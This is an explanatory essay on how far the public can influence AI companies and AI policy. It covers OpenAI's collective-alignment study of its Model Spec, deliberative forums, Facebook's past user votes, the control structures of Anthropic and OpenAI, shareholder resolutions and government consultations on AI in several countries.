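1. OpenAI wrote prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, with four possible answers to each. Three answers represented different views of the ideal response, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.
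2. Each participant ranked the four answers to between five and 20 prompts and explained the ranking.
3. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec.
4. The researchers looked for patterns where people and the AI model disagreed, then proposed changes to the rules.

On average, people agreed with the AI model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

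The 80% measures people's agreement with an AI model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not their approval of the document itself, which they never had to read. OpenAI warns that this model was also trained on data about human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers even where the rules were vague. In that case the figure would overstate how well the written rules match what people want. A set of prompts with more questions about sex and politics would probably have produced a lower figure.

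OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the first, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the value people would place on recognising an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but a researcher could not read explanations from a million people.

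OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one adopted change and the reasons for two rejections.

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable | Adopted | The rule now applies whatever the topic, politician or party |
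| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it but wanted more research and safeguards first |

The adopted change was modest. The old rule already allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them. The new rule defines "general" more clearly and keeps the ban on exploitation. Participants may have made the rule easier to apply, but both versions would permit much the same answers.

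The two refusals are more revealing, because OpenAI did not provide something many participants wanted. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for caution, since participants judged single answers without weighing the wider consequences, such as children's safety in the case of erotica. A person who likes a campaign message tailored to them may feel differently about a machine that sends a different message to each of 50 million voters. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) makes a similar point about safety questions that people cannot fully consider in a brief ranking exercise. But OpenAI designed the exercise and could have explained the risks to participants and asked them again.

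OpenAI never showed participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misunderstood them. It also states that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. Public input is therefore most likely to change default behaviour, which users can often change for themselves, and least likely to change the rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override.

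*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, for which OpenAI returned to many of the same participants. In the first study, people had also rated and written criteria for a good answer. For a manager who asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, they wanted the chatbot to warn about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype. Other criteria conflicted. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include Islamic context, while another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

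The researchers cleaned up about 15,000 such criteria for 986 prompts. They also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. To test the criteria, they asked 982 people, 685 of them from the first study, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, about 75% of the time.

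The criteria are much better at predicting what a crowd will like than what any one person will like. That could help OpenAI find where its models differ from public opinion. But people in the follow-up judged new chatbot answers and were not asked to approve or reject the rule changes OpenAI had drawn from their earlier responses.

### Forums and interviews

People who rank answers alone don't hear objections to their views. Meta tried to fix this by working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which gives participants briefing material, puts them into small discussion groups, lets them question experts, and surveys them before and after the discussions. Their first large forum, in December 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in virtual reality.

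A second forum, in October 2023, involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and was about chatbots. Majorities accepted chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, and chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know about it.

It is hard to credit the forum with Meta's later products, because the participants mostly approved of things Meta wanted to build. In September 2023, a month before they met, Meta had already launched chatbots with human personalities, some of them played by celebrities. The participants' condition that users be informed was the part that could have constrained the company. Showing that the forum had influence would require a product that Meta changed to meet that condition.

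In 2025 the Stanford lab started a forum for several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Its subject was AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. Sharing a forum makes it harder for any one company to slant the questions towards its own product. But the companies may all want to avoid some questions, such as whether to build agents at all, and each can still ignore the results.

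Anthropic took the opposite approach and gave up group discussion to reach more people. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears about AI. About 81,000 people in 159 countries took part. Open questions give people more control over the agenda than a vote on ready-made options, because someone who is asked about their fears can bring up unemployment even if the company would rather discuss tone. But the interviews resemble market research more than a vote, because only users could take part, unlike in Anthropic's survey of the American public, and the interviews were not about any particular decision that the company promised to change.

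### When Facebook let its users vote

Facebook once offered its users more power over its rules than any AI company has. In February 2009 it changed its terms of use in a way that seemed to give it permanent rights over users' photos and messages. After tens of thousands of users protested, it restored the old terms within days. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then promised users a say in future rules. Facebook would hold a vote on any proposed change that attracted more than 7,000 comments, and the result would be binding if at least 30% of active users took part. Otherwise it would be advisory.

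| Vote | Votes cast | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 666,000 | About 60 million | 74% for the new terms | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | About 343,000 | About 270 million | 87% against the new policies | Adopted the new policies |
| December 2012 | About 669,000 | About 300 million | 88% against the changes | Adopted the changes and ended voting |

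Facebook's last vote was partly about whether to keep holding votes. The company argued that the system rewarded the number of comments over their quality. Facebook had about a billion users by then, and fewer than one in a thousand voted. The result would have been binding only if turnout had been about 450 times higher.

A user protest in February 2009 made Facebook withdraw its new terms. The three votes that followed did not give users any further influence, because the majority agreed with the company in one and Facebook prevailed in the other two despite opposition from a large majority.

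The 669,000 users who chose to vote did not represent Facebook's billion users. They were mostly people who cared enough to find a page about privacy policy, and following their vote might have harmed everyone else. Raising the turnout is a poor way to solve this problem. A random sample of 1,000 people can measure the opinion of a billion to within about three percentage points, provided that most of those invited take part, so Facebook could have let such a sample decide. Its 30% rule instead required about 300 million people to vote on a subject that most users had never thought about.

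AI companies have done roughly the reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI recruited small, fairly diverse samples, so turnout was not an obstacle, but they did not promise to put the results into their products. A company could combine the two approaches without any technical obstacle by picking a narrow question, such as how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion, asking a random sample of people to study it, and committing in advance to follow their decision unless doing so would break the law.

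### The question and the veto

To find out why companies rarely make such commitments, Groves, Peppin and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI labs (*Going public*, 2023). The interviewees liked the idea but described many obstacles. Participation is expensive, scattered teams take it up separately, and companies have no incentive to be open about it. Some interviewees also worried about exploiting the participants. Deciding whom to invite is harder for general-purpose AI, because a team that designs a hospital tool can invite patients and nurses, but a chatbot will serve almost everyone.

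These obstacles help to explain why the exercises remain small experiments, but they do not explain the choice of subjects. Every exercise by an AI company described above was about how products behave or what people hope and fear. Anthropic's participants could pick rules for a chatbot but had no option to ask the company to build its next model more slowly. OpenAI's participants could choose among four answers to a prompt, but their choice could not affect who owns the company.

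A company can reasonably run a survey that covers only chatbot manners, but it shouldn't present that survey as democratic control of AI. In *The democratization of global AI governance and the role of tech companies* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal accept that companies can strengthen some democratic values, such as transparency and accountability, but argue that they lack the right kind of authority to make the governance of AI democratic.

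The 1,002 people who wrote Anthropic's public constitution can't vote anyone out if they dislike how the company used it, as voters can when a government misuses their views. They also have no right to a second round. Anthropic can stop inviting them to take part, just as Facebook stopped inviting its users to vote.

The companies' best defence is that they publish their rules, so people outside the process can criticise those rules too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public text helps people tell whether strange behaviour is a mistake or company policy. OpenAI also says that many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, although it does not list them. OpenAI employees propose and approve the final wording internally. Anthropic similarly argued in a 2023 memo that writing a model's values in plain language makes them easier to disclose.

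Publishing the rules does let outsiders spot problems with changes to them. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI released a new version of its rules, built around five values such as honesty and care, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Five days later Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI had moved the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the highest level, which users cannot override, to a level where they can. It had also removed a section headed "Love humanity" and described such cuts as deleting style guidance, which Mowshowitz thought was a mistake.

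Few people outside OpenAI would have known about either change without the published text. Its publication meant that a blogger could explain the changes to thousands of readers within a week, and those readers could complain, switch to another chatbot or write to a legislator. Publication therefore gives the public some influence, though not a vote. Releasing survey data helps in the same way. Anthropic's partners published the votes and the code behind the public constitution, so anyone can work out which rules would have been included under a different cut-off. OpenAI released its participants' rankings and explanations.

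Outsiders can check much less of what happens after the survey ends. The data do not show which of OpenAI's reviewers opposed a proposal, or how much weight they gave to safety, cost or a product team's plans. Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow its rules. It has released tests that compare the models' behavior with the rules.

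A company's veto over public input can protect people as well as silence them. When OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political messages, which survey participants wanted, it arguably protected voters who had not been surveyed. It also gave up possible revenue by not allowing erotica straight away, which suggests that companies do not overrule the public only to make money. But nobody else can overrule the company when its reasons are bad. A rule letting OpenAI set aside public input whenever it sees a serious risk would allow it to refuse to help with political targeting, but also to reject calls to slow down on the grounds that a rival might get ahead.

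## Shareholders, boards and the legal duties of AI companies

Some people outside an AI company's management have the legal power to overrule it. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and in most companies the shareholders elect the board. A company can also let a trust choose directors to protect its mission. If a charity controls the company, state officials can go to court to protect the charity's assets. Ordinary people can buy shares or lobby those officials, but they cannot give the managers orders.

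Employees and investors can force a board to back down even when it has full legal power. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had fired him left. The public had no part in either decision. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over AI safety.

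### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and the commercial arm of OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

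The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. A director meets the duty if they have no conflict of interest and make an informed decision that some person of sound judgement would approve. Two boards could therefore lawfully reach opposite conclusions about releasing the same model.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. Someone who loses a job to Claude is materially affected by Anthropic's conduct but cannot sue the company for balancing the interests badly. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it trades on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares to the public for $83 each in November 2026. At that price, 241 people with 100 shares each could meet the $2 million threshold together. They would still have to convince a judge that no reasonable person would have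 made the directors' decision.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
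| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills the other three board seats and decides most resolutions. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so the founders and the trust together choose every director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director themselves. Outside investors have since lost control of that seat.

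The trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the listing. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Nobody outside the company and the trust votes on who becomes a trustee. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

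The trust's power is also indirect. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that trustees can replace the four directors they elect but have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus that managers must refer the release of a dangerous model to the board. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

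The founders' special share has no expiry date. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that it disappears only once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Public investors could then win the general vote, but the trust would still elect most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would also begin to serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing them would take longer.

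**A small investor's vote.** Suppose an investor bought 100 shares at the offer price, for $8,300. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The fund's shares carry no votes, and neither do those held by Amazon and Google, which *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. About a third of all shares therefore have no vote, which leaves around 11 billion in Class A.

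Investor's share of the general vote = 100 ÷ 11 billion × 49.9% ≈ 1 in 220 million

The investor's $8,300 bought a smaller share of the vote at Anthropic than a single voter had in the 2024 presidential election, in which Americans cast about 155 million ballots.

Even this small fraction overstates the investor's power. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote, so they win if they vote it one way. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which brings their combined vote to around 58%. Anthropic tells investors in the filing that they generally cannot affect any result, "regardless of how they vote." The exception is a deadlock among the founders, when the special share either follows the majority of Class A votes or splits in proportion to them. Lichtenberg describes a split, so the votes of public investors and the founders' own Class A shares would decide the result.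 But there are seven founders, so they could tie only if at least one abstained or left.

Investing a large sum does not bring much influence either. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing but received no vote on general matters. Large suppliers and lenders can negotiate rights in their contracts, as Zinner notes, but a person with 100 shares can't.

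Anthropic defends founder control by arguing that public shareholders might push it to put profit before safety. The company says in its filing that it declined to develop image and video generators, which would have sold well, to save its computing power for research and safety. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) also cites the company's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Investors who wanted a quick return might have opposed both choices. But if the founders change their minds about safety, public shareholders could not stop them by voting.

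### How OpenAI's charity kept control

Because OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, state officials gained a power over it that they do not have over Anthropic. A charity has no shareholders, and members of the public usually cannot sue it for abandoning its purpose. The state attorney general sues on their behalf. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California, so it had to satisfy the elected attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California.

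In 2019 OpenAI created a business under the charity's control and capped the profits that investors could take from it. On 27 December 2024 it announced that it wanted to turn this business into a public benefit corporation. The charity would receive shares that would make it rich and use the money for work in fields such as health care and education, but it would no longer control the company building the AI.

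Opponents had begun organising before the announcement. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked Bonta in January 2024 to investigate whether OpenAI was still acting as a charity. Early in 2025 a coalition of Californian charities and foundations asked him to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In April former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, urging both attorneys general to stop the plan. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a rival company, was also suing OpenAI.

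On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. The attorneys general then negotiated conditions for another five months, and OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

| | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the business | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation |
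| Control | The business runs itself | The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director |
| Charity's stake | Shares, with the amount undecided | 26%, with a right to more if the company grows enough |
| Safety | No special power for the charity | A committee of the charity can halt the release of a model |
| Cap on investors' profits | Removed | Removed |

The committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, according to Stokel-Walker. The attorneys general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. This requirement is stricter than the ordinary duty of directors at a public benefit corporation, who can weigh safety against profits.

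The final terms differed from the plan OpenAI had published, so somebody clearly changed its decision. The attorneys general had the most direct means of changing it. They could have asked a court to block the restructuring, and a long delay would have been expensive because SoftBank, OpenAI's largest new investor, could cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI missed a deadline at the end of 2025. Petitioners alone could not threaten this. No official who could sue backed the later petition to keep GPT-4o, and it failed.

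The campaign's influence on the officials is harder to judge. Both attorneys general were already asking OpenAI questions by December 2024, before the coalition and the open letter appeared, so neither started the review, though Public Citizen's first letter did come earlier. The campaigners supplied legal arguments and publicity, and elected officials have reason to notice when dozens of local charities complain. The campaign probably made the officials less willing to let the charity give up control in exchange for a large payment. But without the officials' legal power, OpenAI would have had little reason to give up its plan.

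The public gained less from the changes in ownership. Critics kept the charity in charge of OpenAI, but the company got the conventional ownership it wanted. Under the old structure, the charity was entitled to any profits left after investors reached their caps, which could have been an enormous sum if OpenAI built transformative AI. Investors can now share in those profits without limit.

It is uncertain whether the charity will use its control. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But she considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the charity mainly handing out grants. OpenAI has made two partial exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the charity's board, and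 Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. For routine releases, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough.

### Shareholder resolutions on AI

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are publicly traded, and their shareholders regularly propose resolutions about AI. In 2025 an investor could propose one after holding $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one. Most resolutions ask for a report and are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if a majority votes in favor. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, said it would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving resolutions off the ballot that season. Companies could then exclude resolutions with less fear of being overruled.

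In December 2024 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, proposed that Microsoft report on how it obtains data for training AI. The proposal won more than a third of the shareholder vote, closer to a majority than most such proposals come. Similar proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2025 also failed.

These results are hard to compare because the founders of Alphabet and Meta own shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of its shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet. If 60% of the votes that Zuckerberg does not control favoured a resolution on AI, the official result at Meta would be 0.6 × 39% = 23%, which the press would report as a heavy defeat. The same level of support would pass the resolution at Microsoft, which has a single class of shares.

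Meta's investors tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings. They had identified a serious problem, but the company resisted them and they could not make Zuckerberg act on it. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to Ya Libnan.

Shareholders have some influence that vote counts don't show. They sometimes withdraw a resolution because the company has agreed to part of it, and a large protest vote can embarrass a board. This pressure works best where directors could lose their seats, which is becoming less common among newly listed companies. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

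### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes using shareholding to spread both the profits of AI and influence over it. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, while people and governments around the world bought shares in them. The host government would still regulate safety and could halt dangerous work, but it would promise not to seize the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares.

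Foreigners would gain a stake in American AI that they could not get from an American state programme. Bostrom also expects countries that own part of the leading company to feel less need to race against it. He says other governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. Under Delaware law, they would first have to own enough shares.

Bostrom tests the model's fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. For an American national project, he assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, which makes the national project more unequal by this measure.

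The comparison works better for money than for influence. Someone who owns 1% of a company's shares gets 1% of any dividends, but has no power over its decisions if another person controls 51% of the votes. Bostrom notes that the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of American-held public equities. If an AI company's shares were distributed that way, with one vote each, the richest 1% could outvote everyone else. A national project with equal votes would give them 1% of the influence, though it would give foreigners none and might not stay democratic.

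The share classes in Bostrom's illustration would weaken public shareholders' influence. Ordinary shares would have one vote each, while those reserved for founders and other key parties could have 1,000 votes each. If the public held 10 billion ordinary shares, founders with 11 million special shares would outvote the public while owning about 0.1% of the company. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely, but his model does not require it.

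Bostrom suggests that charities, pension funds and governments could buy shares for people too poor to invest. This would help spread the profits. It might also spread influence if the institutions asked their members how to vote, but many savers already leave that choice to fund managers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. Bostrom compares letting fund managers vote to electing representatives, although savers did not choose these firms for their views on AI and may not know how they vote.

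Anthropic's listing came close to the investment half of Bostrom's model. Its shares trade publicly, and foreign investors can buy them. A pension fund in Kenya could share in the company's growth, but it would have no more power over Claude than the investor with 100 shares.

Bostrom's protections for investors would also limit what voters can do. He wants governments to promise not to nationalise AI companies or impose special punitive taxes on them, because foreigners may not invest if they fear losing their money. Governments could still impose ordinary taxes and safety rules. But if voters later decided that a few founders had gained too much wealth and power from AI, their government would have given up some of its strongest ways to take it back.

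## Government consultations on AI

In a consultation, a public body invites written comments before it makes a decision. Nobody needs shares or a subscription to take part, and people who never use AI can comment on the same terms as the companies that build it. The comments are nearly always advisory, but officials sometimes have a legal duty to answer them.

American agencies run two kinds of consultation. In a request for information, an agency asks for ideas, often before it has proposed anything, and it can ignore the replies without explaining why. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments on the text and then issues a final rule with the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to consider the comments. Courts have read this as a duty to answer every significant comment, which roughly means one that would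 justify changing the rule if it were correct. If the agency doesn't answer, a court can strike down the rule.

### A comment that stopped a rule

An agency's duty to answer public comments decided a 2024 case about air pollution that drifts between states. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended to reject more than 20 states' plans for reducing ozone and proposed a single federal plan to replace them, according to Justia's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). Some commenters asked what would happen if many of the 23 states dropped out, since the EPA had worked out its requirements for all of them together. Many states did drop out. The EPA gave no reasoned answer in the final rule, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), and the Supreme Court suspended enforcement while the lawsuit continued.

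Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accused the majority of having "dresse[d] up" the comments to find the objection in them, according to a summary by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. A commenter with a good lawyer can avoid this dispute by stating the objection plainly. The commenters also needed somebody willing to sue, and several states and large companies did.

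The ruling left the EPA free to disagree with commenters. An agency that answers an objection well can keep its rule unchanged, so the duty to respond protects commenters from being ignored more than from having their objections rejected.

### The AI Action Plan of 2025

Most people who wrote to the White House about its AI Action Plan lacked even that protection, because the White House had issued only a request for information. Its *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) asked for policy ideas for a plan "to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance." That wording invited suggestions for winning an AI race and left little room for doubts about whether there should be a race.

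Suppose an illustrator wrote to the government in March 2025 that AI companies had trained their models on her drawings without permission. The government posted her letter online on 24 April with 10,067 others and was not required to do anything more. If an agency had been proposing a binding rule on training data, it would probably have had to answer her.

IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by a Washington think tank, counted 9,313 submissions from individuals to the White House's consultation on its AI plan. About 95% of them, roughly 8,800, complained about copyright. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, also found that nearly all individuals raised the issue. The White House's 28-page plan, published on 23 July, did not mention copyright.

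Organisations did better. The IAPP compared the plan with comments from 755 companies, non-profits, universities and other bodies. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examined the requests of the best-known organisations.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| More data centres and electricity | Many organisations | Faster permits, partly through weaker environmental rules |
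| AI education and retraining | Amazon, Google, Carnegie Mellon University and others | Training programmes, building on two earlier executive orders |
| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | An instruction to consider a state's AI laws when awarding some federal money |
| Continued use of the government's AI risk framework | Many organisations | Kept, but without its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
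| Limits on high-risk uses of AI | Many organisations | No limits, only support for testing and research |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing |
| Protection of copyright | Nearly all individuals and many organisations | Nothing |

Technology companies got much of what they wanted, but that does not prove that their comments influenced the plan. On 23 January, two weeks before the request for comments, President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development. The White House published no earlier draft, so outsiders cannot check what the comments changed. It also gave top priority to fighting "woke AI", which only a few organisations had asked for. The administration seems to have had its own agenda, which many companies shared.

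*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the submissions with those in the plan, using software to identify them. Individuals worried mostly about AI's effects on people's lives, while other groups wrote more about its development. The plan's topics were closest to those of the private sector, including security and policy. This supports the IAPP's finding with a different method, but it has the same weakness as evidence of influence. A submission and the plan can also share a topic but support opposite positions on it.

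The White House could defend leaving copyright out of the plan on the grounds that copyright is mainly a matter for Congress and the courts. The plan generally avoided legislative proposals and had no legal force itself. But in his speech announcing the plan, Trump said that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation, which in effect rejected the illustrator's request.

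Some people wanted more drastic measures than copyright protection. Carvão and colleagues describe several hundred letters expressing deep distrust, a few of which called for a halt to AI development. Their software discarded another 485 submissions as frivolous, off-topic or too vague. One of these said AI had "no place in the future of America," which is a clear opinion about whether to build AI but doesn't help an official looking for ways to build it faster.

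More than 90 organisations, including labour unions and consumer groups, wrote a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and released it the day before the White House released its official plan. The AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation* quotes the rival plan's organisers, who charged that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House's version.

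### Australia, the United States and Colombia

The same complaint about being ignored came up under other governments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three consultations on AI, including one the Biden administration held on "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Open-weight models | A roadmap for ethical AI |
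| Open for comment | June to August 2023, nine weeks | February to March 2024, five weeks | January to February 2024, nine days |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Official response | A report linking some measures to particular submissions | A report that did not explain how comments affected it | A final roadmap that did not identify any changes |

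Colombia's ministry issued its final roadmap six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant ones. That would have been fast, but 73 short forms could be reviewed in that time. One respondent had trouble finding the draft.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. They also criticise the low turnout, which was far less than 1% of each population. This is the weaker criticism because, as with Facebook's votes, a larger group of volunteers would not necessarily have been more representative.

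They judge Australia harshly, which also held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller meetings. The government set up a temporary expert group to design safety rules for AI and, by its own account, submissions had asked for specialist oversight. But the group lasted only until September 2024, and in December 2025 Australia dropped the plan for mandatory AI safety rules on which the group had advised.

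In the American case, many anonymous commenters defended open models, and the final report recommended against restricting them for the time being. The recommendation matched those commenters' position, but nobody has established that their comments changed it.

### Britain gives up its preferred option

The criticism that consultations are only for show applies less to Britain. In December 2024 the British government asked for comments on how copyright law should treat AI training. It said it preferred to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner had explicitly opted out. The alternatives were to leave the law unchanged, to require a licence in every case, or to allow training with almost no restrictions.

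The consultation drew more than 11,500 responses. In a progress report a year later, the government said that 88% of those who answered through its online survey wanted compulsory licences and 3% supported its own preferred option. In March 2026 it announced that it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

The government's change of position is strong evidence of public influence, because it had put its original preference in writing. However, the comments were only part of the pressure. More than 1,000 musicians released a nearly silent album in protest, newspapers campaigned against the opt-out, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted for stronger protection. Without this public opposition, comments from 11,500 people might not have changed ministers' minds.

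The 88% figure also doesn't measure British opinion, because writers, artists and musicians had an obvious reason to reply, while people who might benefit from cheaper AI had little reason to notice the consultation. The respondents blocked a change they opposed, but the government did not promise the compulsory licences they wanted.

An American illustrator and a British one could have sent nearly the same letter to their governments. The White House had asked about American dominance in AI, while the British government had asked specifically about copyright and could hardly publish a response that left it out. The British government had also listed the British illustrator's preferred policy as an option, so officials could count her as a supporter of it.

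### Whose comments change a rule

Public influence is easier to trace in binding rules than in strategies, because researchers can compare the proposed text, the comments and the final text. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies between 2016 and 2026, and uses language models to link them to agencies' replies and to changes in the rules.

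Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When agencies modified a provision, they took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments matched to it. For newly added provisions, the share was 26%. A language model identified these cases of direct borrowing, and people who checked a sample confirmed 80% of them. Applying that rate would lower the two figures to about 9% and 21%.

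Shared wording is good evidence that somebody outside the agency affected the text, although both sides may sometimes have copied from the same statute. The percentages exclude comments on provisions the agency left unchanged. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a less flattering result from Love, who examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love suggests that agencies discuss comments partly to defend their rules in court, which the EPA failed to do in the ozone case.

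Businesses have often had more success than other commenters in changing proposed rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but they found no such pattern for other groups.

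One explanation is that businesses write about issues that agencies must consider. In Spangher and colleagues' data, 63% of industry's arguments were mainly about costs and 67% of law firms' were about legal authority. Agencies must weigh the costs of major rules, and they lose in court if they exceed their authority. Individuals spread their arguments over the environment, health, fairness and many other topics.

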